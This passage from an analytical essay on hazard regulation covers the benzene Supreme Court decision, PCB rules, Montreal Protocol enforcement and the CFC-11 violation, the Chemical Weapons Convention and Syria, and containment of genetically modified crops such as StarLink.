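Benzene is much harder to give up. American companies made about 11 billion pounds of it in 1976 for fuels, detergents and many other products, and more than a million workers breathed in small amounts. High exposure causes leukaemia. The federal limit in workplace air was 10 parts per million (ppm), and in 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to lower it to 1 ppm.

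OSHA's policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industries could manage without ruin. It did not base the new limit on an estimate of how many workers would otherwise die. Oil companies sued, and the case went to the U.S. Supreme Court as *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene decision. Five of the nine justices voted to strike down the limit, though they did not agree on the reasons.

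Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion, a *plurality* opinion because fewer than half the court joined it. Congress had defined workplace standards as measures "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment." Stevens reasoned that OSHA therefore had to find that workplaces were unsafe without a standard before it could issue one. A workplace was unsafe only if it exposed workers to a *significant risk*, and OSHA had to show that such a risk more likely than not existed. "Safe" did not mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe.

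The U.S. Supreme Court did not set a numerical cut-off for significant risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from chlorinated drinking water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. He also allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions where scientists were uncertain, as long as reputable experts supported those assumptions.

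He had practical reasons for demanding an estimate. Workplaces used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and under OSHA's policy any of them could justify the strictest limit an industry could afford, however small the benefit. OSHA had also not applied its own reasoning consistently. Although it thought that benzene levels below 0.5 ppm might also cause cancer, it required medical checks only at or above that level because the extra checks would cost too much for what they achieved.

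An industry witness had estimated that exposure at existing levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate as far too low. But even at that rate, exposure would kill 15 of those workers, or one in 2,000, if they all stayed in their jobs for 45 years. That risk is half of Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example and 500,000 times his one-in-a-billion one. OSHA might have been able to defend its limit with the industry's own estimate.

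### The dissent and the cost of waiting

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by three other justices. He first argued from the text. Another part of the Act told OSHA to choose the standard that best ensured, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health." Congress had already limited this duty with the words "feasible" and "material", and Marshall thought the plurality had invented a third limit.

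Marshall's argument about evidence is more important for regulation in general. Leukaemia may appear from two to more than 20 years after exposure, and few employers had kept good records of benzene levels that long ago. Companies had also only recently had to reduce exposure towards 10 ppm, so nobody could expect direct evidence about lower levels for many years. If OSHA had to measure the risk first, either workers would bear the danger in the meantime, or OSHA would have to produce a number from arbitrary assumptions, which Marshall thought would "deceive the public" about how much it knew.

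OSHA eventually produced the numbers. Its *Benzene* (1987) set the limit at 1 ppm averaged over eight hours, with a maximum of 5 ppm for short periods, and this is still the federal limit. In *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, Nicholson and Landrigan (1989) calculated that exposure above 1 ppm during the delay of about nine years would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. Some of these deaths should not be attributed to the court, because an estimated 370 workers were breathing more than 10 ppm, which the old limit already prohibited.

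That wide range supports both sides. The 1978 standard would have cost about $34 million a year to maintain, after several hundred million dollars in the first year. On the industry witness's estimate, the yearly cost alone comes to about $100 million for each death prevented. On Nicholson and Landrigan's estimate, it is about $600,000 to $10 million. Stevens was right that the size of the risk matters, since the rule looks wasteful at $100 million per death prevented and reasonable or even cheap at the lower figures. But Marshall was right that waiting for a reliable number could lead to hundreds of deaths.

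I think the better reading of the case is that a regulator should have to give a rough estimate but should not have to wait for a precise one.

Even the new limit left workers at considerable risk. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), OSHA expected 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm and went no lower because it did not think industry could. This rule resembles the principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonable, and it can leave a great deal of risk behind. Compare it with the dyes:

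| Hazard | Estimated lifetime risk | Result in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Orange No. 17 in cosmetics | 1 in 19 billion | Banned |
| Red No. 19 in cosmetics | 1 in 9 million | Banned |
| Benzene at work, 1 ppm | 1 in 100 | Allowed |

The permitted risk from benzene was 190 million times the forbidden risk from the orange dye. These estimates rest on different assumptions, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference. The usual defence is that a lipstick maker can choose another colour, whereas an oil refinery can't avoid benzene. That justifies some difference, but it is hard to believe it justifies one this large.

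### PCBs and "totally enclosed" uses

Polychlorinated biphenyls, or PCBs, came closer than benzene to needing strict containment. Manufacturers used them in transformers and capacitors because they resist fire and do not conduct electricity. Their stability also means that they last for decades after they escape, and they build up in fish and in the animals that eat fish. Monkeys that ate food with less than 10 ppm of PCBs had stillbirths and young with birth defects. By 1975, up to 400 million pounds had entered the environment, and about a quarter of it was already in contact with wildlife and people. Most of the rest lay in landfills, where it could still leak out.

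PCBs were the only class of chemicals that Congress banned by name in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. From January 1978 companies could make, sell or use them only in a "totally enclosed manner". Manufacture had to stop a year later, and distribution six months after that. EPA could still authorise other uses if they posed no "unreasonable risk". It could also grant one-year exemptions from the bans on manufacture and distribution to companies trying in good faith to find a substitute.

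Congress defined "totally enclosed" to require less than perfect containment. Under the definition, which EPA quoted in its proposed rule, a use qualified if it would ensure that any exposure of people or the environment was "insignificant". EPA then put most electrical transformers, and all capacitors and electromagnets, in this category, which freed them from the ban on use. It also left out any material with less than 50 ppm of PCBs, whereas its earlier disposal rule had started at 500 ppm.

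The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, challenged both decisions. The D.C. Circuit struck them down in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1980) because EPA had no substantial evidence for them. EPA had found that it could not determine a safe level of exposure and that any release of PCBs must count as significant. Given those findings, it needed good evidence that millions of pieces of equipment would not leak and that material just under 50 ppm did not matter, since a cut-off that is convenient for inspectors may still allow harm.

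The same court upheld EPA's permission for eleven uses that were not enclosed, such as servicing old transformers. For these uses, EPA had weighed the danger to health and the environment, the available substitutes and the economic effects of a ban. The D.C. Circuit therefore did not demand zero leakage, but it rejected exceptions for leaks that EPA had only assumed were unimportant.

EPA rewrote the rules in the early 1980s. It let owners keep most existing electrical equipment for the rest of its useful life, but they had to inspect many transformers and repair leaks. In 1984 it also accepted a compromise between environmental groups and the chemical industry on PCBs that form by accident when factories make other chemicals. Products may contain up to 50 ppm, but a manufacturer's yearly average must be below 25 ppm. The court had rejected EPA's earlier use of the 50 ppm limit, but this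 time EPA attached conditions and had a better record to support it.

### What happened to PCBs after the ban

PCB concentrations in Lake Michigan trout fell by roughly 90% between the mid-1970s and 1990, and have fallen more slowly since. States around the Great Lakes still advise people to limit how much of some fish they eat, because old PCBs keep seeping out of sediment and waste.

The ban was only partly responsible for the decline in PCBs. Monsanto, the main American manufacturer, had restricted its sales to makers of transformers and capacitors in 1972 and stopped production in 1977, before the first deadline. But without the law, another company could have started making PCBs. The law also controlled what happened to equipment already in use, which stopping production could not do.

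Some of that equipment is still running. US law sets no general deadline for replacing the remaining PCB transformers, although owners must register those with the highest concentrations with the federal government. PCBs also remain in old light fittings and in the window sealant of some schools. Most other countries have joined the Stockholm Convention, a treaty under which governments were to work towards ending the use of PCBs in equipment by 2025 and to deal with the waste by 2028. The United States signed but never ratified it.

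The American ban on PCBs has failed to stop them from leaking for almost 50 years. It has still probably worked well compared with having no ban, because PCBs persist for so long that every pound not made prevents decades of exposure.

### What tolerances do for a rule, and what they hide

A tolerance gives inspectors a level to measure against. If the limit for benzene is 1 ppm, an employer can install a monitor and know whether it is obeying the law, and a court can check. In practice, a limit of zero means "less than the best available instrument can find", so a company that changes nothing may start breaking the law when someone invents a better instrument. Inspectors would also find violations almost everywhere and have to choose which ones to pursue. Their choices would amount to an unofficial tolerance, and it would be better to publish an official one and defend it. Regulators of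 genetically modified crops set thresholds for stray genetic material for similar reasons.

Publishing a number can also make a risk look more acceptable than it is. EBSCO's *Congress Sets Standards for Chemical Additives in Food* reports that opponents of tolerances made this argument in the 1950s. They objected that a pharmacologist would find a dose that seemed harmless to animals, divide it "arbitrarily" by a hundred and call the result safe, and consumers would then trust an additive that might be dangerous over a lifetime. *The Synergist* raises a similar concern about significant risk at work, which it calls "risk creep". If regulators accept one death, they may find it easier to accept two or three.

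Separate limits can also add up to too much. Suppose people can safely take in 10 micrograms of a chemical a day, and the limits for bread, apples and water each allow 4. Someone who consumes all three could take in 12 micrograms without any company breaking the law. This is why the 1996 pesticide law requires EPA to add up exposure from different sources. OSHA's benzene limit has no such requirement, so it doesn't account for the petrol fumes a refinery worker breathes at home.

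It is easy to exaggerate how much very small risks add up. The D.C. Circuit noted that someone would need exposure to more than 2,000 chemicals, each with a one-in-a-million risk, to reach a hundredth of the risk from smoking. That assumes the chemicals don't make each other more harmful, which toxicologists often haven't tested. For larger permitted risks, accumulation is a serious problem even without such interactions. Three separate exposures that each carry a one-in-100 risk of death carry a combined risk of nearly three in 100.

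Industry can influence a tolerance more easily than a ban, because the number depends on information that companies hold. A limit based on feasibility depends on what it would cost to go lower, and employers know those costs better than OSHA does and have a reason to overstate them. The cosmetics association that wanted the FDA to approve Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 supplied one of the two risk assessments. Government scientists did their own, which is a sensible safeguard.

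Companies can also influence zero standards by lobbying over what they cover. US law does not count an ingredient as a food additive if experts generally recognise it as safe, and manufacturers have long been able to make that judgement themselves without telling the FDA. ABC News' *Trump officials propose new scrutiny of food additives and ingredients* (2026) reports a plan to make manufacturers provide more information about new ingredients. Farber (2026), in *FDA's Worrisome Proposal on Toxins in Food Additives*, finds some of the FDA's proposed changes to additive rules reasonable but warns that one could expand the use of toxic additives.

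## Ozone-depleting substances and chemical weapons: bans with violations

American courts could make EPA rewrite its rules on PCBs, but they had no power to close PCB factories in other countries. An international ban depends on governments that may cheat or ignore violations. Members have broken both the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Factories in China secretly made a banned gas for years, and Syria attacked its own people with nerve gas after promising to give up its chemical weapons. If premise 3 is right that a rule some people will certainly break is not worth the burden it imposes, neither treaty should have achieved much.

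### How the Montreal Protocol works

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) aren't flammable or poisonous to people, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone.

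The protocol limits each country's production and consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve CFCs by the end of the century, but they tightened the schedule as evidence showed worse damage to the ozone layer and substitutes improved. Rich countries had to give up CFCs for most purposes by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

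Some uses stayed legal. Asthma patients kept their CFC inhalers until companies had developed other kinds, and farmers could apply to keep using methyl bromide, a fumigant, where they had no practical alternative. The limits also leave out *feedstock*, chemicals that a factory uses up in making something else, because negotiators assumed very little of it would escape.

Trade rules and money gave countries reasons to join the treaty. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would have lost most of its suppliers and customers. Rich members also pay into a fund that has approved more than $4 billion since 1991 to convert factories and train technicians in developing countries. The fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

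### Smuggling in the 1990s

When the American ban took effect in 1996, tens of millions of cars had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. Converting an air conditioner could cost hundreds of dollars, and a tax of more than $5 a pound made the remaining legal supply of CFC-12 expensive. Russia had missed its deadline to stop production, and China and India could still make CFCs legally. Smugglers bought the gas cheaply abroad and often labelled it as recycled, since the treaty allowed trade in recycled CFCs and customs officers could not easily tell them from new ones. In Miami, officials ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value.

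Estimates of the worldwide illegal trade in the mid-1990s ran to 20,000 tonnes a year or more. The world had made about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so smugglers were replacing only a few percent of that output. Governments then made smuggling harder. In 1997 they agreed that every member must license its imports and exports of these chemicals, and donors paid Russia to close its CFC plants by the end of 2000. Demand also fell as old cars were scrapped.

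### The CFC-11 violation

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, but old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly. However, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration of CFC-11 at measuring stations far from any factory fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast.

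Scientists can work out emissions from a slowdown like this without finding the source. If *B* is the amount of gas in the air, *E* the yearly emissions and *τ* the average time the gas survives, then

yearly change in *B* = *E* − *B*/*τ*.

CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere, so about 2 percent of it breaks down naturally each year (Associated Press, 2018). Suppose the atmosphere holds 1,000 units. If 20 break down in a year but the total falls by only 8, emissions must be 12. If the annual fall then slows to 4, emissions must have risen to 16, an increase of a third.

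The calculation could be wrong if natural processes had started removing the gas more slowly, so Montzka and his co-authors looked for other signs of a new source. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, which suggested a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial chemicals. The team estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, or about 25 percent. Changes in the stratosphere might explain up to half of that increase, but the rest suggested that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

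In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the location of the emissions using two stations, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed overhead, and the spikes grew after 2012. The team used weather data to simulate where the air had come from and found that yearly emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

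That accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded no increase. Nobody has firmly located the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no station close enough to detect a regional source.

Air measurements can't show who used CFC-11. But the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* adds that the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal factories.

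Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) estimates that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than the 7,200 tonnes it emitted each year before the violation began. There is some doubt about how much the scientists contributed to this decline. Emissions of two chemicals linked to making CFC-11 dropped a year or two before emissions of CFC-11 itself, so production may have started to fall before Montzka and his co-authors published in May 2018. Enforcement also couldn't remove the illegal gas already in new foam, which may hold up to 112,000 tonnes and will leak it for decades.

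### What the violation did to ozone recovery

EFCTC, a European industry group for fluorocarbon makers, said that the extra emissions added only about 1 percent to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect recovery even if they continued. In Technology Networks' *Emissions of an ozone-destroying chemical are rising again*, however, Montzka expected minor damage if governments acted soon and substantial delays if they didn't. The UN's 2018 ozone assessment supported him, calculating that recovery over the Antarctic would come about 20 years later if total CFC-11 emissions stayed at their recent level instead of declining. The emissions fell within a few years, so the world seems to have avoided a delay nearly that long.

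The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Those dates come from the UN's 2022 assessment. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

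The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor test of the treaty. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), attributes to unusual weather. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, says it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much ozone-depleting gas as in 2000. Without the treaty, the air would probably have held far more of this gas. Newman and his colleagues calculated in 2009 that uncontrolled growth in CFCs would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

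The legal exemption for feedstock may now do more damage than the illegal factories did. Factories lose more feedstock than the negotiators assumed, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The treaty also led many companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons as well. NOAA's *2022 News & Events* (2022) estimates that compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

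### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Because industry needs many poisonous chemicals, the convention defines a weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity suit that use. For example, chlorine may be used to treat water but not to fill bombs. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

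Three lists, called *schedules*, tell inspectors where to look:

| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | At most 1 tonne per country. Laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | Some | Plants declare amounts above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
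| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Very large | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declarations. Its staff can inspect Schedule 2 plants that handle more than ten times the declaration threshold and Schedule 3 plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year.

These thresholds apply only to declaration and inspection, and they are generous. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, yet a factory can make 29 tonnes of it a year without declaring any. The treaty still prohibits turning even one kilogram of it into a weapon. But inspectors are unlikely to find such a small amount, so in practice the treaty relies on the difficulty of building a large arsenal unnoticed.

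A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site at short notice. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) notes that the organization's staff can't start an investigation unless a member asks for one.

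### Declared stockpiles and actual attacks

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, more than 90 percent of it American or Russian. Inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States destroyed its last rocket in Kentucky on July 7, 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

Syria used chemical weapons even after handing over its declared stockpile. In August 2013 its government killed around 1,400 people with sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria was not yet a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, though it had joined an older treaty against using poison gas. Under threat of American air strikes, it joined the convention weeks later and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction abroad. But in 2017 it used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun, killing about 90 people. In 2018 its forces dropped chlorine on Douma and killed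 43.

Inspectors had suspected for years that Syria was hiding chemical weapons. OPCW (2024) counted 19 unresolved problems with Syria's declaration, 11 years after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and in May 2026 the inspectors reported a large undeclared cache. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that it included more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta.

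Later searches found another production facility, according to ThePrint. In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, which were unfilled. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026. But Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts the declaration will ever be completely accurate.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone smeared a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal, his daughter and a police officer were poisoned but survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with him, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that, according to a lawyer for the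 public inquiry, had held enough poison to kill thousands. Britain blames Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies it. In 2020 another Novichok nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

Novichoks were not on any schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention at the time of the Salisbury attack, and members added them only in 2019. Using one as a weapon was already illegal because the treaty defines weapons by purpose, but chemical plants had no specific duty to declare them.

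Ukraine says that Russian troops also use tear gas to drive its soldiers out of their positions. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a 79-page national report on one such case. Russia's envoy called part of the evidence a fabrication. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that an OPCW laboratory had confirmed the presence of tear gas, and that 34 countries and the EU urged Russia to stop. Laboratory tests can identify a chemical without showing who released it. If Russia has used tear gas repeatedly, that would be a serious breach by one of the treaty's most powerful members.

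### Detection and correction

Controlling a hazard involves detecting and stopping violations as well as preventing them. If a violator releases an amount *q* each year, and others take *D* years to detect the violation and then *R* years to stop it, the total release is *q*(*D* + *R*). A factory that emits 1,000 tonnes a year will release 6,000 tonnes if inspectors close it after six years, but only 1,000 if they close it after one. Faster detection and correction can therefore reduce the total release as much as having fewer violations.

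This worked for CFC-11 because the gas does its damage over decades, and a few extra years of emissions made little difference to the ozone layer, which will take until the 2060s to recover. Sarin kills most of its victims within minutes or hours. Investigators can help prevent the next attack, but they could not save the people killed at Khan Shaykhun.

Small quantities also matter much more for nerve agents, because a single hidden shell can kill a crowd, while CFCs do harm roughly in proportion to the total. UN inspectors estimated that one type of rocket fired at Ghouta held about 56 litres of sarin. If governments had destroyed 99.99 percent of the declared 72,304 tonnes, the remaining 7 tonnes, if all sarin, could have filled more than 100 such rockets.

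South Korean and Japanese stations could also measure CFC-11 in air from China without the Chinese government's permission. In Syria, inspectors had to work from the government's own declaration and could visit only the sites it allowed. They still noticed gaps in the declaration, but detecting them was of limited use because for a decade nobody could make the government comply. Neither air strikes nor the loss of voting rights produced a full declaration, and the inspectors made their breakthrough only after the regime fell.

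Independent detection requires funding. The Conversation (2019) noted gaps in the regional monitoring of ozone-depleting gases, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track recovery is disappearing. With less monitoring, another secret factory might run for longer before anybody noticed.

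A ban is also easier to enforce when few people can make the banned substance. A small number of large companies, led by DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs, so regulators knew whom to watch. The later violation was harder to stop because small workshops could open and close quickly. Nerve agents are difficult to make well. The cult Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on a sarin plant and still produced an impure batch for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people. Purer sarin would probably have killed many more.

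### Did these bans work only because they were easy?

A sceptic could say that both treaties required little of governments, because companies could replace CFCs cheaply and armies had little use for gas, so the changes would have happened anyway. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the more general argument that governments often comply with treaties because they sign ones that require little of them.

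Governments sometimes went further or acted earlier than the treaties required, and violations tended to occur where compliance was expensive. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s by more than the original Montreal Protocol required. The US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons in 1985, years before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. CFC smugglers did best where drivers faced a large bill for converting their cars' air conditioning, and Chinese foam makers used banned CFCs where the legal chemical cost more.

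CFC substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont stopped its research on alternatives around 1981, when new rules looked unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Companies then developed them faster than most people had expected. The Montreal Protocol also made progress where substitutes were poor. In 2005 the United States obtained an exemption for about 9,500 tonnes of methyl bromide, 37 percent of what it had used in 1991, largely because strawberry and tomato growers had no good replacement. Over the next dozen years its exemptions shrank to almost nothing.

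Gas is much less effective against modern soldiers, who have masks and protective suits, than against civilians and rebels, who usually don't. The claim that chemical weapons have little military value is therefore only half true. Iraq killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with gas in the 1980s, and Assad evidently found it useful too. The American decision of 1985 was also less of a renunciation than it seems, because Congress approved new chemical weapons to replace the old ones. The United States stopped making the new weapons in 1990, when it agreed with the Soviet Union to end production. The convention was still being negotiated at the time.

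Syria is the best test of whether the ban affects a government that really wants chemical weapons. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in the war up to 2019, most of them with chlorine. Assad's forces apparently relied on chlorine, which any country can buy, because he had given up most of his sarin. This was a poor result for a treaty that bans all such attacks, but chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin, and no later attack killed nearly as many as the one on Ghouta. The disarmament of 2013 and 2014 probably saved lives even though Syria cheated. The threat of air strikes deserves some of the credit, since Syria is unlikely to have joined the convention without it.

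Easy conditions therefore explain part of the success of both treaties, so it is risky to expect similar success from a ban on something that governments badly want. The treaties may still have been worth the money. The OPCW costs its members somewhat under $100 million a year. At the $10 million per life that Sunstein uses, it would need to prevent about ten deaths a year to justify its budget, though this excludes what governments and companies spend on declarations and destroying old weapons.

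## Genetically modified crops: rules written for expected escape

Unlike a hidden shell of sarin, a modified plant can reproduce, and one plant can produce thousands of seeds. Biologists worried about reproduction well before anyone planted a modified crop. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to end the moratorium that researchers had placed on some of their own gene-splicing experiments. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that the effectiveness of containment should "match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk."

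Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The scientists thought a few experiments were too dangerous to attempt with the containment they had. They also wanted precautions to be strictest at the start, because experience might show that the dangers were smaller than they feared. The US government issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

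Crops grow outdoors, where they can't be sealed in, and American regulators don't try to contain most modified ones. Once the Department of Agriculture (USDA) has cleared a crop, farmers can usually plant it like any other, and by 2013 modified varieties covered 93 percent of the country's soya area and 90 percent of its maize. Confinement rules mainly cover field trials and crops that make drugs or industrial chemicals. But American farmers also export grain to countries that have not approved the same crops, where a gene that is legal in the United States can count as a leak.

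### How genes leave a field

A *transgene* is a gene that engineers have inserted from another organism. It can leave a field in four main ways:

- **Pollen** blows or rides on insects to other plants. Researchers have detected gene flow from canola (oilseed rape) nearly 3 kilometres from its source, and from a modified grass 21 kilometres away.
- **Seed** falls from lorries, sticks to machinery or blows away.
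- **Volunteers**, plants that sprout from seed left by an earlier crop, carry the gene into the next season.
- **Mixing** happens in silos, ships and mills, and when somebody puts the wrong label on a sack.

Growers reduce pollen flow by leaving a gap between fields, planting border rows or sowing at different times. The following year, they destroy any volunteers, which are plants that grow from seed left in the field. To prevent mixing, they can clean their machines or use separate ones, and test grain before it enters a shared silo. Seed companies have long used similar methods to keep ordinary varieties pure, but they could accept a little mixing.

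Canadian regulators predicted in 1995 that modified canola would cross with other canola, but approved it without strict confinement. After two seasons of commercial growing, modified canola was appearing in fields where nobody had sown it. Some plants resisted two weedkillers, although each variety sold was resistant to only one. Scientists later tested 33 lots of certified seed that should have had no transgenes, and 32 contained them.

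### Barriers built into the plant

Engineers can also try to make the plant itself less able to spread its genes. Some plants are engineered to produce no working pollen. In others, the transgene sits in the chloroplasts, where photosynthesis takes place. Most species don't pass on chloroplasts through pollen. A third method, which critics call "terminator" technology, makes the seeds sterile.

All of these methods leave gaps. A plant without pollen can still set seed if a neighbour fertilises it, and chloroplast genes travel in seeds. Sterile seeds stop farmers from saving part of their harvest to sow the next year, which made the method very unpopular. Daniell (2002) reviewed the options and found that no strategy suited every crop and that a combination might work best.

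In 2001 USDA asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study ways of confining genetically engineered organisms. Ohio State University's *Federal Panel Reviews Options for Confining Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2004) reports that the council's committee concluded no known biological method was likely to be 100 percent effective, but several together could come close. The council also advised regulators to consider what would happen if confinement failed.

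If an isolation distance stops 99 percent of stray pollen and sterility stops 99 percent of the rest, one pollen grain in 10,000 gets through. If the field would otherwise have fertilised ten million seeds on other farms, about 1,000 seeds there will still carry the transgene. That is a trivial share of a grain harvest, but it could be enough to establish a weed. The calculation assumes that the two barriers fail independently, but a worker who mislabels a sack of seed can bypass both.

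FoodNavigator's *Can we really limit gene flow?* (2004) reports a similar result from modellers in Wisconsin and Minnesota, who found that containment strategies could fail quickly. In 2005, the ecologist Michelle Marvier and the plant scientist Rene Van Acker considered it virtually certain that transgenes would move beyond their intended destinations, largely because people make mistakes, and unlikely that anyone could retrieve an escaped gene. They wanted regulators to judge each transgene on the assumption that it has a good chance of escaping.

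ProdiGene grew maize containing a vaccine for pigs. In 2002 the company failed to remove volunteers, plants that sprout from a previous crop's seed, from two old test sites. At one, the modified maize got into harvested soybeans, and the authorities destroyed 500,000 bushels worth about $2.7 million. At the other, they destroyed all the maize within 400 metres. Containment failed, but inspectors caught the leak early enough to limit it.

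The Biotechnology Industry Organization replied in its *BIO Statement on NAS Report on Biotech Organisms* (2004) that deciding whether and how to confine each organism had been "the heart and soul of federal regulation" from the beginning. That is a fair description of the principle, but a company that left drug-making maize to flower among food crops was not following it, and an inspector had to find the plants.

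### StarLink: maize for animals only

In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink maize for animal feed but not for human food. StarLink makes an insect-killing protein, Cry9C, which broke down slowly in tests that imitate digestion, one sign that it might cause allergies. The approval depended on farmers and grain merchants keeping StarLink apart from other maize that looked the same.

StarLink pollen reached neighbouring fields, and the grain got mixed with ordinary maize in silos. In September 2000 campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. Farmers had planted the crop on less than half a percent of the US maize area, but food companies recalled about 300 products.

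The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found no antibodies to Cry9C in blood from 17 people whose symptoms could have been an allergic reaction. EPA's scientific advisers thought the test too uncertain to settle the question. The economists Troy Schmitz, Andrew Schmitz and Charles Moss later estimated that maize growers lost between $26 million and $288 million in revenue. In 2003 the companies involved agreed to pay farmers $110 million.

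The recall worked slowly. *The GM Contamination Register* (Price and Cotter, 2014) reports that StarLink was still turning up in American maize three years later. Researchers also found it in food on sale in Saudi Arabia in 2009 and 2010. By 2008, though, so little remained in the United States that the government stopped recommending routine tests. EPA also decided to stop approving crops for animals but not people, because it now expected such crops to get into human food.

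### LibertyLink rice: a large loss without a known injury

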